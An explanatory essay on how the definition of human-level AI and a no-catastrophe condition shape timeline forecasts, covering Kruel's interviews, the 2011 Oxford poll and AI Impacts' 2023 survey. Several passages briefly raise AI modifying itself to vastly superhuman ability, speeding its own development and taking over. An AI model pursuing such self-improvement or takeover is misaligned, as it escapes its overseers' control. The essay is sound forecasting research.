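# Loosely human-level AI as a forecasting target, and timelines that assume no catastrophe halts progress

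## What a timeline forecast states, and where the two-clause question came from

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) will exist by some year. Some forecasters extrapolate measured trends, some model the cost of computing, and many surveys ask experts for dates. Every forecast needs a description of the system that would count. It also rests on an assumption, often unstated, about what will happen in the rest of the world in the meantime.

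One question from the early 2010s includes both a target and a no-catastrophe condition. It asks when AI will be "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, with the assumption that no global catastrophe halts progress. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong under the name XiXiDu, settled on that wording in his *Interview series on risks from AI*, a set of email interviews with researchers that he began in 2011.

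Forecasting targets vary a good deal in how capable the AI must be. Full artificial general intelligence (full AGI) means AI at least as good as humans at practically every cognitive task. Kruel's looser target, loosely human-level AI (the loose target for short), means AI at least roughly as good as humans in a few named fields. It may be far better than humans in some of those fields, and its weaknesses outside them do not count. Surveys often use a third term, HLMI, but they differ on whether it stands for "human-level" or "high-level" machine intelligence and on how they define it, so a reader needs the survey's definition to interpret an HLMI date.

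### Reading three dates

A forecaster who expects a technology but is unsure when it will come can give an arrival distribution, which is the probability, for each future year, that the technology will exist by then. This probability can only stay level or rise from one year to the next. It need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think the technology might never exist.

Survey respondents usually give only three points on the curve: the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of arrival. The 50% point is the median date. In 2011, Shane Legg, a computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave Kruel the years 2018, 2028 and 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

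By subtraction, Legg put 40% on the ten years between 2018 and 2028, and another 40% on the twenty-two years after that. The last 10% covers everything later than 2050, including never, and the three dates do not show how he would have divided it. Legg thought the machine was as likely to arrive after 2028 as before it, so the date is not a prediction that it arrives that year. The distance from 2028 to 2050 shows how much later he thought it might be.

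A median date alone doesn't show that distance, and two forecasts can share a median yet disagree sharply about how late human-level AI might arrive. In a blog post on 31 December 2011, Legg described his forecast differently, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with its long tail towards late years) with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A log-normal curve with those two properties, counted in years from 2011, crosses 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036. That median is within about a year of the one he gave Kruel, but the 90% date is about fourteen years earlier. Legg may have used "mean" loosely, or he may have given a more cautious 90% date when asked for one directly.

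A forecaster who puts 15% on "never" has no 90% date, because their cumulative probability levels off at 85%. One who puts 60% on "never" has no median date either. Survey researchers have to decide how to count such answers, and the published medians depend a little on that choice.

The no-catastrophe condition requires conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that A and B both happen divided by the probability that B happens. In effect, we discard every possible future in which B fails and find the share of the remaining futures in which A holds. Legg's figures provide an example. Suppose 2018 ends with no human-level machine. That rules out the 10% he had placed on arrival by then and leaves 90%. He had placed 40% on arrival between then and 2028, so the probability of arrival by 2028 is now 40/90, or about 44%. The median date moves to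 roughly 2031, if we spread the next 40% evenly over the years from 2028 to 2050. Legg would not have had to change any of his original estimates to get these results.

A survey with the condition "assuming no global catastrophe" asks respondents to do the same with a different B. They should set aside futures in which a catastrophe stops the work and give dates based on the remaining ones.

### The Oxford poll of January 2011

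The no-catastrophe condition came from a questionnaire that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, gave to attendees of its Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results. The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine able to take a person's place in "virtually all cognitive tasks", even those that call for social skills, common sense or creativity in science, which is close to full AGI. The first question asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching this milestone, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Respondents who thought it unreachable could write "never".

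Thirty-five people handed in a form, a response rate of about 41%. Their median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

A result like this involves two kinds of median. Each respondent's 50% date is the median of that person's own arrival distribution, and 2050 is the median of those dates across respondents. The median 10% and 90% dates may come from other people, so perhaps nobody at the conference held the forecast 2028, 2050, 2150. Taking the median across respondents usefully keeps extreme answers from distorting the result. One 50% date was the year 3050, and one 90% date was the year 10,000. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080.

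Two of the thirty-five answers implied that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and three more put the probability that it ever arrives between 50% and 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom say their medians describe "the remaining responses", which suggests that they left these five out. But they also give each latest date as the maximum "besides 'Never'", which suggests that they kept at least some of them. If they left all five out, the published medians are a little early for the whole group, though five answers out of thirty-five could not have moved them far.

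It matters more that the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence and then to answer a poll about it. On a five-step scale of how much they had thought about such questions before, they averaged 3.75, just short of "minor research focus". Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the others in fields from physics to literature. Sandberg and Bostrom call it an informal poll of a self-selected group and want readers to take it with "a large grain of salt", not least because members of visiting groups probably held similar views. The 2050 median is decent evidence of what an interested and well-read audience thought in early 2011, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

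### Kruel's interviews

Kruel's first version of the question repeats the Oxford poll's wording exactly, as does another question on his list, which asks for a milestone that would put human-level machine intelligence within five years. His series page also lists the Oxford report as further reading. He very probably copied both questions from the poll, but he left out its definition of "human-level machine intelligence", so Legg received the term undefined. Later in the same interview, Legg remarked that "human level" is a rather vague term, since a machine will be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

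Kruel emailed academics, told them that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic post, and asked for permission to publish their answers on LessWrong. He said he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI. The question about dates came first, but most of his questions concerned danger: human extinction, rapid self-improvement and the value of safety research. At one point he said he was writing to many hundreds of researchers. Those who agreed included Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI as a discipline, the machine-learning researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Littman, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

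With the first instalment, Kruel printed eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One regarded speculation about AI as a waste of time. Another thought that no single event would count as the arrival of human-level AI, and that there would instead be a series of human-level abilities, some of which machines already had. Some who agreed to be named also refused to give a year. The dates therefore come from people who thought the question could be answered, and these may well be the people who thought human-level AI was closest.

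Underneath the main question Kruel put a formal restatement, which Legg also received:

P(human-level AI by year *y* | no wars ∧ no disasters ∧ beneficial political and economic development)

In the formula, the bar means "given" and the wedge means "and". The formula was presumably meant to make the question precise, but its conditions differ from those in the wording. The wording excludes only a global catastrophe that halts progress, while the formula excludes every war and disaster, even those that don't affect AI research, and also requires that politics and the economy go well. A respondent who followed the wording would therefore still have allowed for a long recession or a regional war, which the formula rules out. Legg gave a single set of dates, and his reply doesn't show which version he had in mind.

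Kruel changed the target as the series went on. Several respondents had complained about "human-level", so he replaced it with four named fields, and the question in *QA with experts on risks from AI 3* is about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". At the same time, he moved beneficial political and economic development from the formula into the question. The revision history of XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* shows that "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" was added last, following a LessWrong commenter's suggestion. On the series' talk page, Kruel defended his care over the wording, writing that he had twice asked the LessWrong community to refine the questions and had changed them both times.

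| Version of the question | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early, as sent to Legg | Human-level machine intelligence, undefined | No global catastrophe halts progress; the formula adds no wars, no disasters and beneficial development |
| Third instalment | Roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | Beneficial political and economic development, and no global catastrophe halts progress |
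| Final | The same, "or better, perhaps unevenly" | The same |

Some respondents changed or reinterpreted the question. In *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nilsson said that intelligence has too many components for one date. He instead gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 for a target he preferred, AI that performs around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. In the third instalment, Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that the system processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, though its behaviour and capability might differ. On that reading, a system could meet the target without being very good at mathematics.

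The figures that people usually quote from the series come from a later summary, *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI. The summary counts 37 interviewees. Twenty of them gave all three dates, and their median answers are 2025, 2035 and 2070. Adding seven people with less complete answers gives a set of 27, of whom AI Impacts classes 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. This group is more specialised than the Oxford audience, and it leans towards people who had chosen to work on general intelligence and so presumably thought it was achievable.

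AI Impacts prints the final wording and correctly says that Kruel asked each person "something similar to" it. That qualification matters a lot because the respondents answered different questions. Legg, who gave a full set of dates, answered the early version, Wang answered the middle version as he interpreted it, and Nilsson answered a question he had written himself. The 2035 median therefore pools answers about several targets, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the date by which experts in 2011 and 2012 expected loosely human-level AI. Nobody can work out from the pooled figure how far it is from that date.

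The same caution applies to comparing the series with the Oxford poll. Kruel's medians are earlier by three years at the 10% point, fifteen at the 50% point and eighty at the 90% point. An easier target, a condition that assumes good politics as well as no catastrophe, and a group with more AGI researchers would each produce a gap in that direction. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since one source has twenty answers and the other about thirty.

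### Why each clause can move a date

Any system that counts as full AGI also meets the loose target, since science, mathematics, engineering and programming are all cognitive tasks. A consistent forecaster must therefore give the loose target at least as high a probability of arriving by any given year, and a median date no later than the one for full AGI. The size of the gap depends on how long the forecaster expects a machine that is good at mathematics to stay bad at something else people can do. An earlier survey of attendees at a 2009 AGI conference, which Sandberg and Bostrom cite for comparison, gives an idea of the scale. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 for an AI that could pass third grade and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality work.

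The no-catastrophe condition restricts which futures the forecast covers rather than what counts as the machine. A respondent who follows it gives a catastrophe-free forecast, which sets the risk of a halting catastrophe to zero. Someone planning for the actual world needs an all-things-considered forecast, which includes that risk along with wars, bans and other interruptions. In some futures, a catastrophe in 2035 halts progress that would otherwise have produced AI in 2040. Including these futures lowers the probability of arrival by any given year and pushes the median date later. The demand for beneficial development goes further, because it also excludes futures in which progress merely slows.

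The condition matters more when the target is further away, because there is more time for a catastrophe to happen first. A respondent who expects the target in ten years has to assume away only a decade of risk, but some of the people who filled in the Oxford form thought full AGI was a century away, so they had to assume away a hundred years of risk to answer.

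## The target: at least human level, with uneven strengths allowed

How far away human-level AI is depends on what counts as human-level. Kruel's final wording resulted from arguments with his respondents and readers about whether a human-level machine has to resemble a human.

Several respondents assumed that "human-level" meant human-like. In the second instalment, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Kruel that an artificial brain could resemble ours only if it had gone through a very similar evolutionary history. He thought a machine without that history might be clever, but its intelligence would lie in other areas. He gave no dates. A LessWrong commenter complained that well-informed people kept taking "human-level" to mean the human-like machine of science fiction and then criticising that idea. The commenter suggested telling them that it meant a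 system about as good as humans or better, "perhaps unevenly", at activities such as programming, engineering and research.

Kruel's third instalment named very similar fields, but neither it nor the fourth allowed for unevenness. Under the fourth, a commenter objected that "roughly as good as humans" at several fields still required an AI to have human-like abilities. That wording required what the commenter called a "magical matching" of several skills to human level, which respondents were right to reject. The commenter proposed adding "(or better, perhaps unevenly)" to the question to make human level a lower bound. Another reader doubted that there was a problem, since "human-level" could mean able to solve the same problems as a human in the same time, however the machine worked inside. Kruel agreed to the change anyway.

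Legg had already made the same point to Kruel. Peter Gacs, who works on computational complexity, made it again in the fourth instalment and thought it was true of machines at the time. He explained that people build machines to enhance and complement human abilities, and that machines overtake us at some tasks as a side effect of being made useful. Nothing in that process would bring all of a machine's skills to human level at the same time.

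### Matching, a floor under four fields, and a floor under everything

Giving each skill a number makes the difference between these readings easier to see. Let s_i(t) be the performance of the best AI system in field i in year t, divided by the performance of whichever humans serve as the standard, so that 1 is human level. Let ε be a small margin that stands for "roughly".

| Reading | What has to be true in year *t* |
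|---|---|
| Matching | 1 − ε ≤ s_i(t) ≤ 1 + ε for every field at the same time |
| Loose target | s_i(t) ≥ 1 − ε for science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Full AGI | s_i(t) ≥ 1 − ε for practically every cognitive task |

Matching requires AI to be neither much worse nor much better than humans at each skill, so an AI can fail to match by being too good. Suppose AI comes within the margin of human mathematicians in 2030 and surpasses it in 2033, but comes within the margin of human engineers only in 2036. Then there is no year in which both skills are near human level, and matching never happens, although the AI ends up better than people at both. Matching across all cognitive tasks will not happen, because computers far surpassed humans at arithmetic long ago and nobody would build an AI that couldn't use that ability. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*,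 also uses the example of arithmetic, and argues that "human-level" makes people picture an AI competing with humans on an even footing, when a machine with the full set of human skills would be what we'd normally call extremely superhuman.

Some philosophers doubt that AI will pass through a human-like stage. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which surpasses human ability in restricted applications and stays far below it in others. Schneider uses the idea to criticise the common assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. If she is right, a respondent who took Kruel's earlier wording to mean matching human ability should have answered "never", and a reader of the results would have mistaken that answer for pessimism about AI.

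Let T_i be the year in which AI first reaches human level in field i, and assume that developers don't lose a skill once they have it and can combine the skills in one system. Without the ceiling, the loose target is met in the latest of the four years T_i. If AI reaches human level in mathematics in 2027, programming in 2028, engineering in 2033 and science in 2036, the date is 2036, and by then AI has had nine years to improve on human mathematicians.

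Full AGI arrives only when AI reaches human level on the last of a much longer list of abilities, so it can't arrive before the loose target if both use the same human standard. But someone who compares AI with leading scientists for the loose target and with the average adult for full AGI could expect full AGI first without contradiction.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and last updated his review in 2016. He argued from the same reasoning that by the time an AI reaches human level at the last occupation on anyone's list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. It might therefore seem to "woosh" past the milestone. He made an exception for cases where the skills most relevant to improving AI are the last to reach human level. That exception matters for Kruel's target because its four fields are more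 or less those skills.

### Four fields or ten

Reaching human level in every field is harder than reaching it in one, and how much harder depends on how closely progress in the fields is correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives each field an 80% chance of reaching human level by some year. If the fields are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, for four fields and 11% for ten. If they always reach human level at the same time, the chance is 80% however many fields there are.

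An 80% chance for each of the four fields is actually compatible with anything from 20% to 80% for Kruel's target. Each field has a 20% chance of being late, so if no two are ever late in the same future, the chances of failure add up to 80%. That could happen if developers had too few people for every field and always neglected one. With ten fields, the lowest possible figure is zero.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, there is a 70% chance of a general breakthrough that brings every field to human level by the year in question. Without the breakthrough, each field has an independent one-in-three chance of getting there. Each field still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8, but the chance that all four get there is now just over 70%, and for ten fields it is about 70%. When most of the probability comes from a common cause, adding fields to the list barely lowers the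 chance that all of them reach human level.

Kruel's respondents seem to have disagreed about this. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher, expected people to build a "core" AGI first and then spend five to twenty years on research, engineering and training before it reached human level in most domains. Eray Ozkural, another AGI researcher, also imagined one right program that developers would then have to train, and thought that covering all four fields could take longer than training it in basic science. On both views, progress in all the fields depends on first building a shared program, and the fields separate somewhat during training. Gacs expected machines to take over creative tasks one after another, which is closer to treating the fields as independent. For people who think like Gacs, the number of fields the question names matters a great deal.

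The effect on a median date can be large. If the fields are independent, an even chance of having all four requires about an 84% chance of each (the fourth root of one half). With ten fields, it requires 93%. A forecaster who gives the year by which a typical field has an even chance of arriving has chosen a date with only a 6% chance of having all four. This mistake is easy to make because the question lists the fields in a single phrase and asks for a single date.

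### Why science, mathematics, engineering and programming

*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, a page that collects the interviews, includes the last version of Kruel's questions but no reason for his choice of fields. His other questions make the reason fairly clear. Right after asking for dates, Kruel asked how much more difficult it would be, once such an AI existed, for humans or AIs to build one that was substantially better at the same activities. Later he asked how likely an AI with these skills was to modify itself until it was vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. People use science, mathematics, engineering and programming to build AI. A machine with those skills might take over the work of improving machines, and Kruel's interviews were mainly about that danger.

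One reader of the second instalment wanted to go further and define the target as a system with a structure that allowed general intelligence and human-level skill at improving its own source code. Another replied that most AI researchers didn't think of this as a benchmark, whether or not they should, and would give more informative answers about a milestone they had considered. Kruel's four fields are a reasonable compromise, because researchers know what it means to be good at mathematics and the list still covers most of what AI development requires.

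Two of his respondents thought that the gaps in the question's coverage mattered. John Tromp, who studies the mathematics of the game of Go, said that success in these disciplines required too much understanding of the real world and too much social interaction for computers to manage in his lifetime. Michael Dyer, who works on natural language, thought that technical tasks were much easier for computers than language was, and that machines would have to understand language before they could dominate humans. The dispute is about how far the loose target is from full AGI. If a good scientist must be able to follow a conversation, judge a colleague's reliability and work out why a piece of equipment keeps failing, then AI can't reach the target in science before it has those skills. An AI can still meet the target with weaknesses outside the four fields, provided they don't make it bad at science.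 If Tromp is right, the four fields depend on many of the skills that the question leaves out, so the loose target is not much easier to reach than full AGI.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar target in a 2021 series of blog posts on forecasting transformative AI. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He introduced the term partly to avoid the debate over artificial general intelligence. He thought something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

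PASTA and the loose target both leave out poetry, child care and most of the economy, but Karnofsky described a job to be done, while Kruel described competence in fields. An AI that could prove theorems, write programs and design experiments as well as professionals might meet the loose target even if people still had to run the laboratories, obtain materials and decide which projects to fund. If those activities are needed to speed up science, the AI isn't PASTA. Karnofsky also said that a collection of systems would count, whereas Kruel asked about "artificial intelligence" without specifying whether four specialised programs would count.

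PASTA will probably be the harder target for this reason, but it doesn't have to be. A collection of systems might automate research while remaining worse than human mathematicians at mathematics, if it could compensate by running enormous numbers of experiments. It would then count as PASTA without meeting the loose target.

### What "roughly" leaves open

Kruel's wording replaced one vague term with a list that contains several more. The most obvious is "humans". Most adults can't write a program or prove a theorem, so matching the average adult at these things would be no achievement for an AI. Kruel surely meant professionals. He specified "roughly professional human-level competence" in his question about self-modification, but not in the question about dates, which respondents had to answer first. Even "professional" covers a wide range. A commenter on the second instalment asked whether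 human-level competence at improving source code meant that of an average human, an average professional programmer or the best one.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also argues that there is no single human level, because humans differ so much in any kind of cognitive work. It then defines grades of general-purpose AI. "Human-competitive" systems perform tasks at an average human level and sometimes exceed it. "Expert-competitive" systems perform most tasks at the level of human experts, and "full" AGI does essentially everything at or above the level of the top experts. No human meets this definition of full AGI, which requires something more like a large group of experts combined. Two people who agree completely about the future of AI can still give different dates for "AGI" if one is using this definition and the other is thinking of a competent office worker.

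Grace thinks people tend to confuse a machine that can do what a human does at any price with one that can do it for a human wage. The first might come years before the second, and it should matter much less economically. Dyer refused to give Kruel percentages for a related reason. He said that one must distinguish a technology's first breakthrough from the time when it becomes cheap enough to be commonplace, and pointed out that several decades separated the first mobile phone from the billions in use.

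Muehlhauser shows what it takes to pin these things down. He suggested counting a machine as high-level machine intelligence if, for 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, it could

- perform at least as well as the median-skilled person paid to do the job,
- after six months of training or less,
- at no more than 10,000 times that person's cost.

The cost limit is generous: if the person costs $50 an hour, the machine may cost $500,000 an hour. If costs halved every year, a machine at that limit would take a little over thirteen years to reach the human wage. If they fell tenfold every year, it would take four. A forecaster who thinks the first such machine will be very expensive should therefore give quite different dates for "possible" and "affordable", and Kruel's respondents had no way to tell which he wanted.

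Muehlhauser thought different purposes could call for different numbers. Someone interested in jobs might ask when machines will be able to do 70% of occupations at the cost of a human worker, after twelve months of training. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis, and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in each after one month of training, at any cost. This second target is close to Kruel's, which also names specific fields and ignores the rest, but it includes negotiation in place of mathematics.

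Kruel's wording also leaves open how fast the AI must be and how much human help it may have. An AI that takes ten years to prove a theorem that a mathematician could prove in a month gets the same result, but too slowly to be useful. The reader who wanted to define human level as solving the same problems "within the same time" would have excluded it. In the fourth instalment, Monica Anderson, who founded an AI company, pointed out that the program Mathematica could already solve a scientific problem once a person had turned it into equations and supplied the values of the variables. She didn't count this as AI, because a human had done the hard part. The question of how much help is allowed also comes up whenever a person chooses the problem, breaks it into steps or checks the output.

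### Averages, shares and minimums

Another ambiguity is whether strength in one field can make up for weakness in another, and later definitions differ as a result. Kruel's parenthesis most naturally means that it can't. On that reading, an AI must at least equal humans in every field, and "unevenly" describes how far it exceeds them in some. But "roughly as good as humans" at four things could also mean roughly as good overall, in which case excellent mathematics might make up for poor engineering.

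In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) average an AI's scores on ten broad abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard. The abilities are drawn from the psychology of human intelligence and include mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. Each is worth up to ten percentage points, and performance beyond the maximum earns nothing extra, so superhuman arithmetic can't make up for weaknesses elsewhere. But a system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth still gets 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that score and no long-term memory storage would have something like severe amnesia.

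*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), grades AI performance by comparison with skilled adults: a "competent" system is at least at the 50th percentile, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. A general system gets a grade if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, rather than on average or on all of them, and it may be much better on some. Like Muehlhauser's 95% of occupations, this definition lets an AI fail at a few things altogether.

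Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice matters. One scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while the other scores 85 on all ten.

| Rule | Nine at 100, one at 10 | All ten at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 91 | 85 |
| Abilities at 80 or above | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 85 |

The uneven system has a higher average score but a much lower minimum. Since real AI systems have tended to be uneven, definitions based on the average will usually give earlier dates than those based on the minimum, if both use the same abilities and pass mark.

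Allowing an AI to lack one or two skills also raises the odds considerably. In the earlier example, ten independent skills with an 80% chance each gave an 11% chance of having all ten. The chance of having at least nine is 38%, and the chance of having at least eight is 68%. The odds of reaching full AGI, which requires a minimum level on practically every cognitive task, therefore depend heavily on how people interpret "practically".

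Which rule is best depends on whether the skills can replace each other. A research project might have ten stages that each take a human ten days. If an AI does nine stages a hundred times as fast as a human but can't do the tenth at all, the project never finishes without help. The minimum describes that situation well. If a person does the tenth stage at normal speed, the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100, which is about nine times as fast. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, because the part you can't speed up comes to take most of the total time. So one weak field severely limits an AI researcher, but an AI that falls short of the loose target in a single field could still make research several times faster if people do the work it can't.

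Averaging across fields may be fine for an examination, which is a different kind of task. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is whether, before 2040, a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, in a two-hour test set by expert interviewers. These fields are nearly the same as Kruel's. But the test compares total scores, so a machine could pass with weak physics if its mathematics were good enough. Passing would therefore be strong evidence that the machine was competitive with good students overall, but rather weaker evidence that it met the loose target, which requires at least human level in every field.

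### Whether human level is the right threshold

In *Simon Möller's Shortform*, Möller argues that "human-level AGI" is no longer a useful concept because "human-level" makes people expect a system somewhat like a human. He would just say "AGI" and define it as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human. His objection is to the name, and Kruel largely answers it in his parenthesis by telling respondents not to expect a human-like profile.

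A deeper objection is that AI can match human results without having the same skills. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters were almost certainly worse than their opponents at judging positions at a glance, but won because they could search many more moves. The strongest Go programs later beat the best human players, even though they could fail to detect that a chain of stones was slowly encircling their own. Nobody had noticed this weakness until much weaker players learned to exploit it. Anyone who had listed the skills needed to play Go at the highest level would have included noticing when you are being surrounded, and would have wrongly concluded that the programs couldn't play at that level.

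The same could happen in research. Human scientists need good taste in problems because they can pursue only a few. An AI that could try every promising direction at once and then sift the results might not need that taste, in which case anyone waiting for machines to develop scientific judgement would wait too long.

The best reply is that this objection applies to lists of inner skills, whereas the loose target sets a minimum for results in each field. If an AI makes discoveries as good as those of human scientists by brute search, it counts as being as good as humans at science, and nobody has to check whether it has taste. A chess program that beats the world champion is better than humans at chess, however it chooses its moves. An AI can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another within the same field, as long as the work is as good, but it can't do this across fields.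 An AI that is excellent at programming still has to match humans at proving theorems.

The target still has problems despite this reply. An AI can also use strength in one field to make up for weakness in another. For example, it might make up for poor engineering theory by writing and running millions of simulations, though one might then say that it has become good at engineering. A more serious problem is that the consequences Kruel asked about could begin before AI reaches human level in all four fields. With people covering its weakest field, AI might speed up its own development enough to close the remaining gap quickly. It would then reach the loose target only after the period when a warning would have been most useful.

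An AI could also meet the target before it had those consequences. An AI as good as one human researcher, at the same speed and cost, would add about as much to progress as hiring one more person. It would transform research only if developers could run it faster or more cheaply, make many copies of it, or use it in fields where it was already far ahead of humans. Kruel's question allows for all of these advantages, but an AI could meet the target without any of them.

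## How far forecast dates move when the definition changes

The best evidence of how much the definition affects forecasts comes from surveys that give similar people different definitions at the same time. AI Impacts runs the largest of these. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers.

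AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast one of two targets, both much stricter than loosely human-level AI and neither called AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines that meet the same standard in any occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

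In aggregate, the 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

The 69-year gap is strange because the two targets sound so alike, and the dates are also in the wrong order. A former AI Impacts employee explains in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" broadly enough to include an occupation, which would be one large, complicated task. Machines that could do every task could then do every occupation, so HLMI should not have had the earlier date.

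### Two ways of asking for a date

Some of the variation in these surveys comes from the format of the question. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities format). It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years format). Someone with a settled view of how likely the milestone was by each date would give consistent answers in both formats.

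Respondents gave earlier dates when asked for the year an event would reach a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year. For HLMI, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format (fixed probabilities) and 34 years away in the second (fixed years). A gap also appeared for a more ordinary milestone, a machine that can do the job of a retail salesperson. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers and found that people who received fixed years gave a median answer of a 50% chance by 2043. Only about 15% of people who received fixed probabilities put their 50% date in 2043 or later.

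Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average everyone's probability for each year. The 2047 date is the year when that average reaches 50%, whereas the Oxford poll's 2050 was the median of the individual dates.

The question format also matters for the older polls, because the Oxford questionnaire and Kruel's interviews both asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would reach fixed probabilities. If Sandberg and Bostrom had instead asked their audience how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years, they might well have reported a date decades after 2050.

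Could the format explain the gap between tasks and occupations? Adamczewski's figures for the median answer to each question make it possible to check.

| What respondents had to estimate in 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
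| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, changing the question format from fixed probabilities to fixed years moves the 50% point from 20 years to 40. Keeping fixed probabilities but asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it from 20 years to 70. The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the fixed-years format, where the typical respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years but gave full automation only a 10% chance within 50.

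The published gap is larger than 50 years partly because some respondents estimated the probability of full automation only for fixed years, the last of which was 2073. Most of them still thought it unlikely by then, so their 50% dates come from extending a fitted curve beyond their last estimate.

### Why occupations come later than tasks

AI Impacts changed several things at once when it switched from asking about tasks to asking about occupations, and nobody has separated their effects. Grace and colleagues list some possible causes of the gap between the two forecasts but say they don't know what accounts for it. The LessWrong post covers much the same list and concludes that none of the explanations is fully satisfactory.

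Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People asked about the full automation of occupations would have had reason to give later dates if they expected a disruption. But only an extreme expectation could explain the whole difference by itself. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and full automation a 2% chance, so disruptions would have to prevent the machines in 28 of every 30 futures that would otherwise have had them by 2043. The former employee also doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the missing condition to matter, which seems right.

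Another possibility is that people ignored the instruction to think about feasibility, because "full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which machines are already doing the work. If so, they were forecasting half a century or more in which companies keep hiring people for jobs that machines could do better and for less money. Someone could believe that, but it would be odd if most of a large group did.

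Other answers in the survey count against the possibility that respondents took "task" to mean only mental work but thought of plumbers and surgeons when they read "occupation". They would then have to expect robotics to lag decades behind everything else, even with help from machines that could do any mental task. But researchers asked when a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house gave a 50% date only 17 years away, and they expected laundry folding within ten years.

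The explanation that best fits the rest of the data is that people took a task to be something short and well specified. A job consists of such tasks plus a good deal of vaguer responsibility. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years a machine could take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, do the study and write a publishable paper. They placed the full automation of their own occupation, "AI researcher", further off than any of the 39 specific tasks on the list. The latest of those tasks was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, at 27 years.

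The preceding questions probably pushed people in the same direction. Before the HLMI question, many respondents estimated dates for four tasks from the list, most of which they expected within ten years. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This made them think about the hardest case, which full automation depends on entirely, so their answers may have been more careful. The people who answered about tasks had no equivalent prompt.

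One reader of the post suggested that respondents might put full automation in the distant future to avoid admitting the possibility of an AI takeover, which is what automating managers and political leaders would amount to. But "every task" includes management too, so this explanation works only if "occupation" made people think of bosses and "task" didn't.

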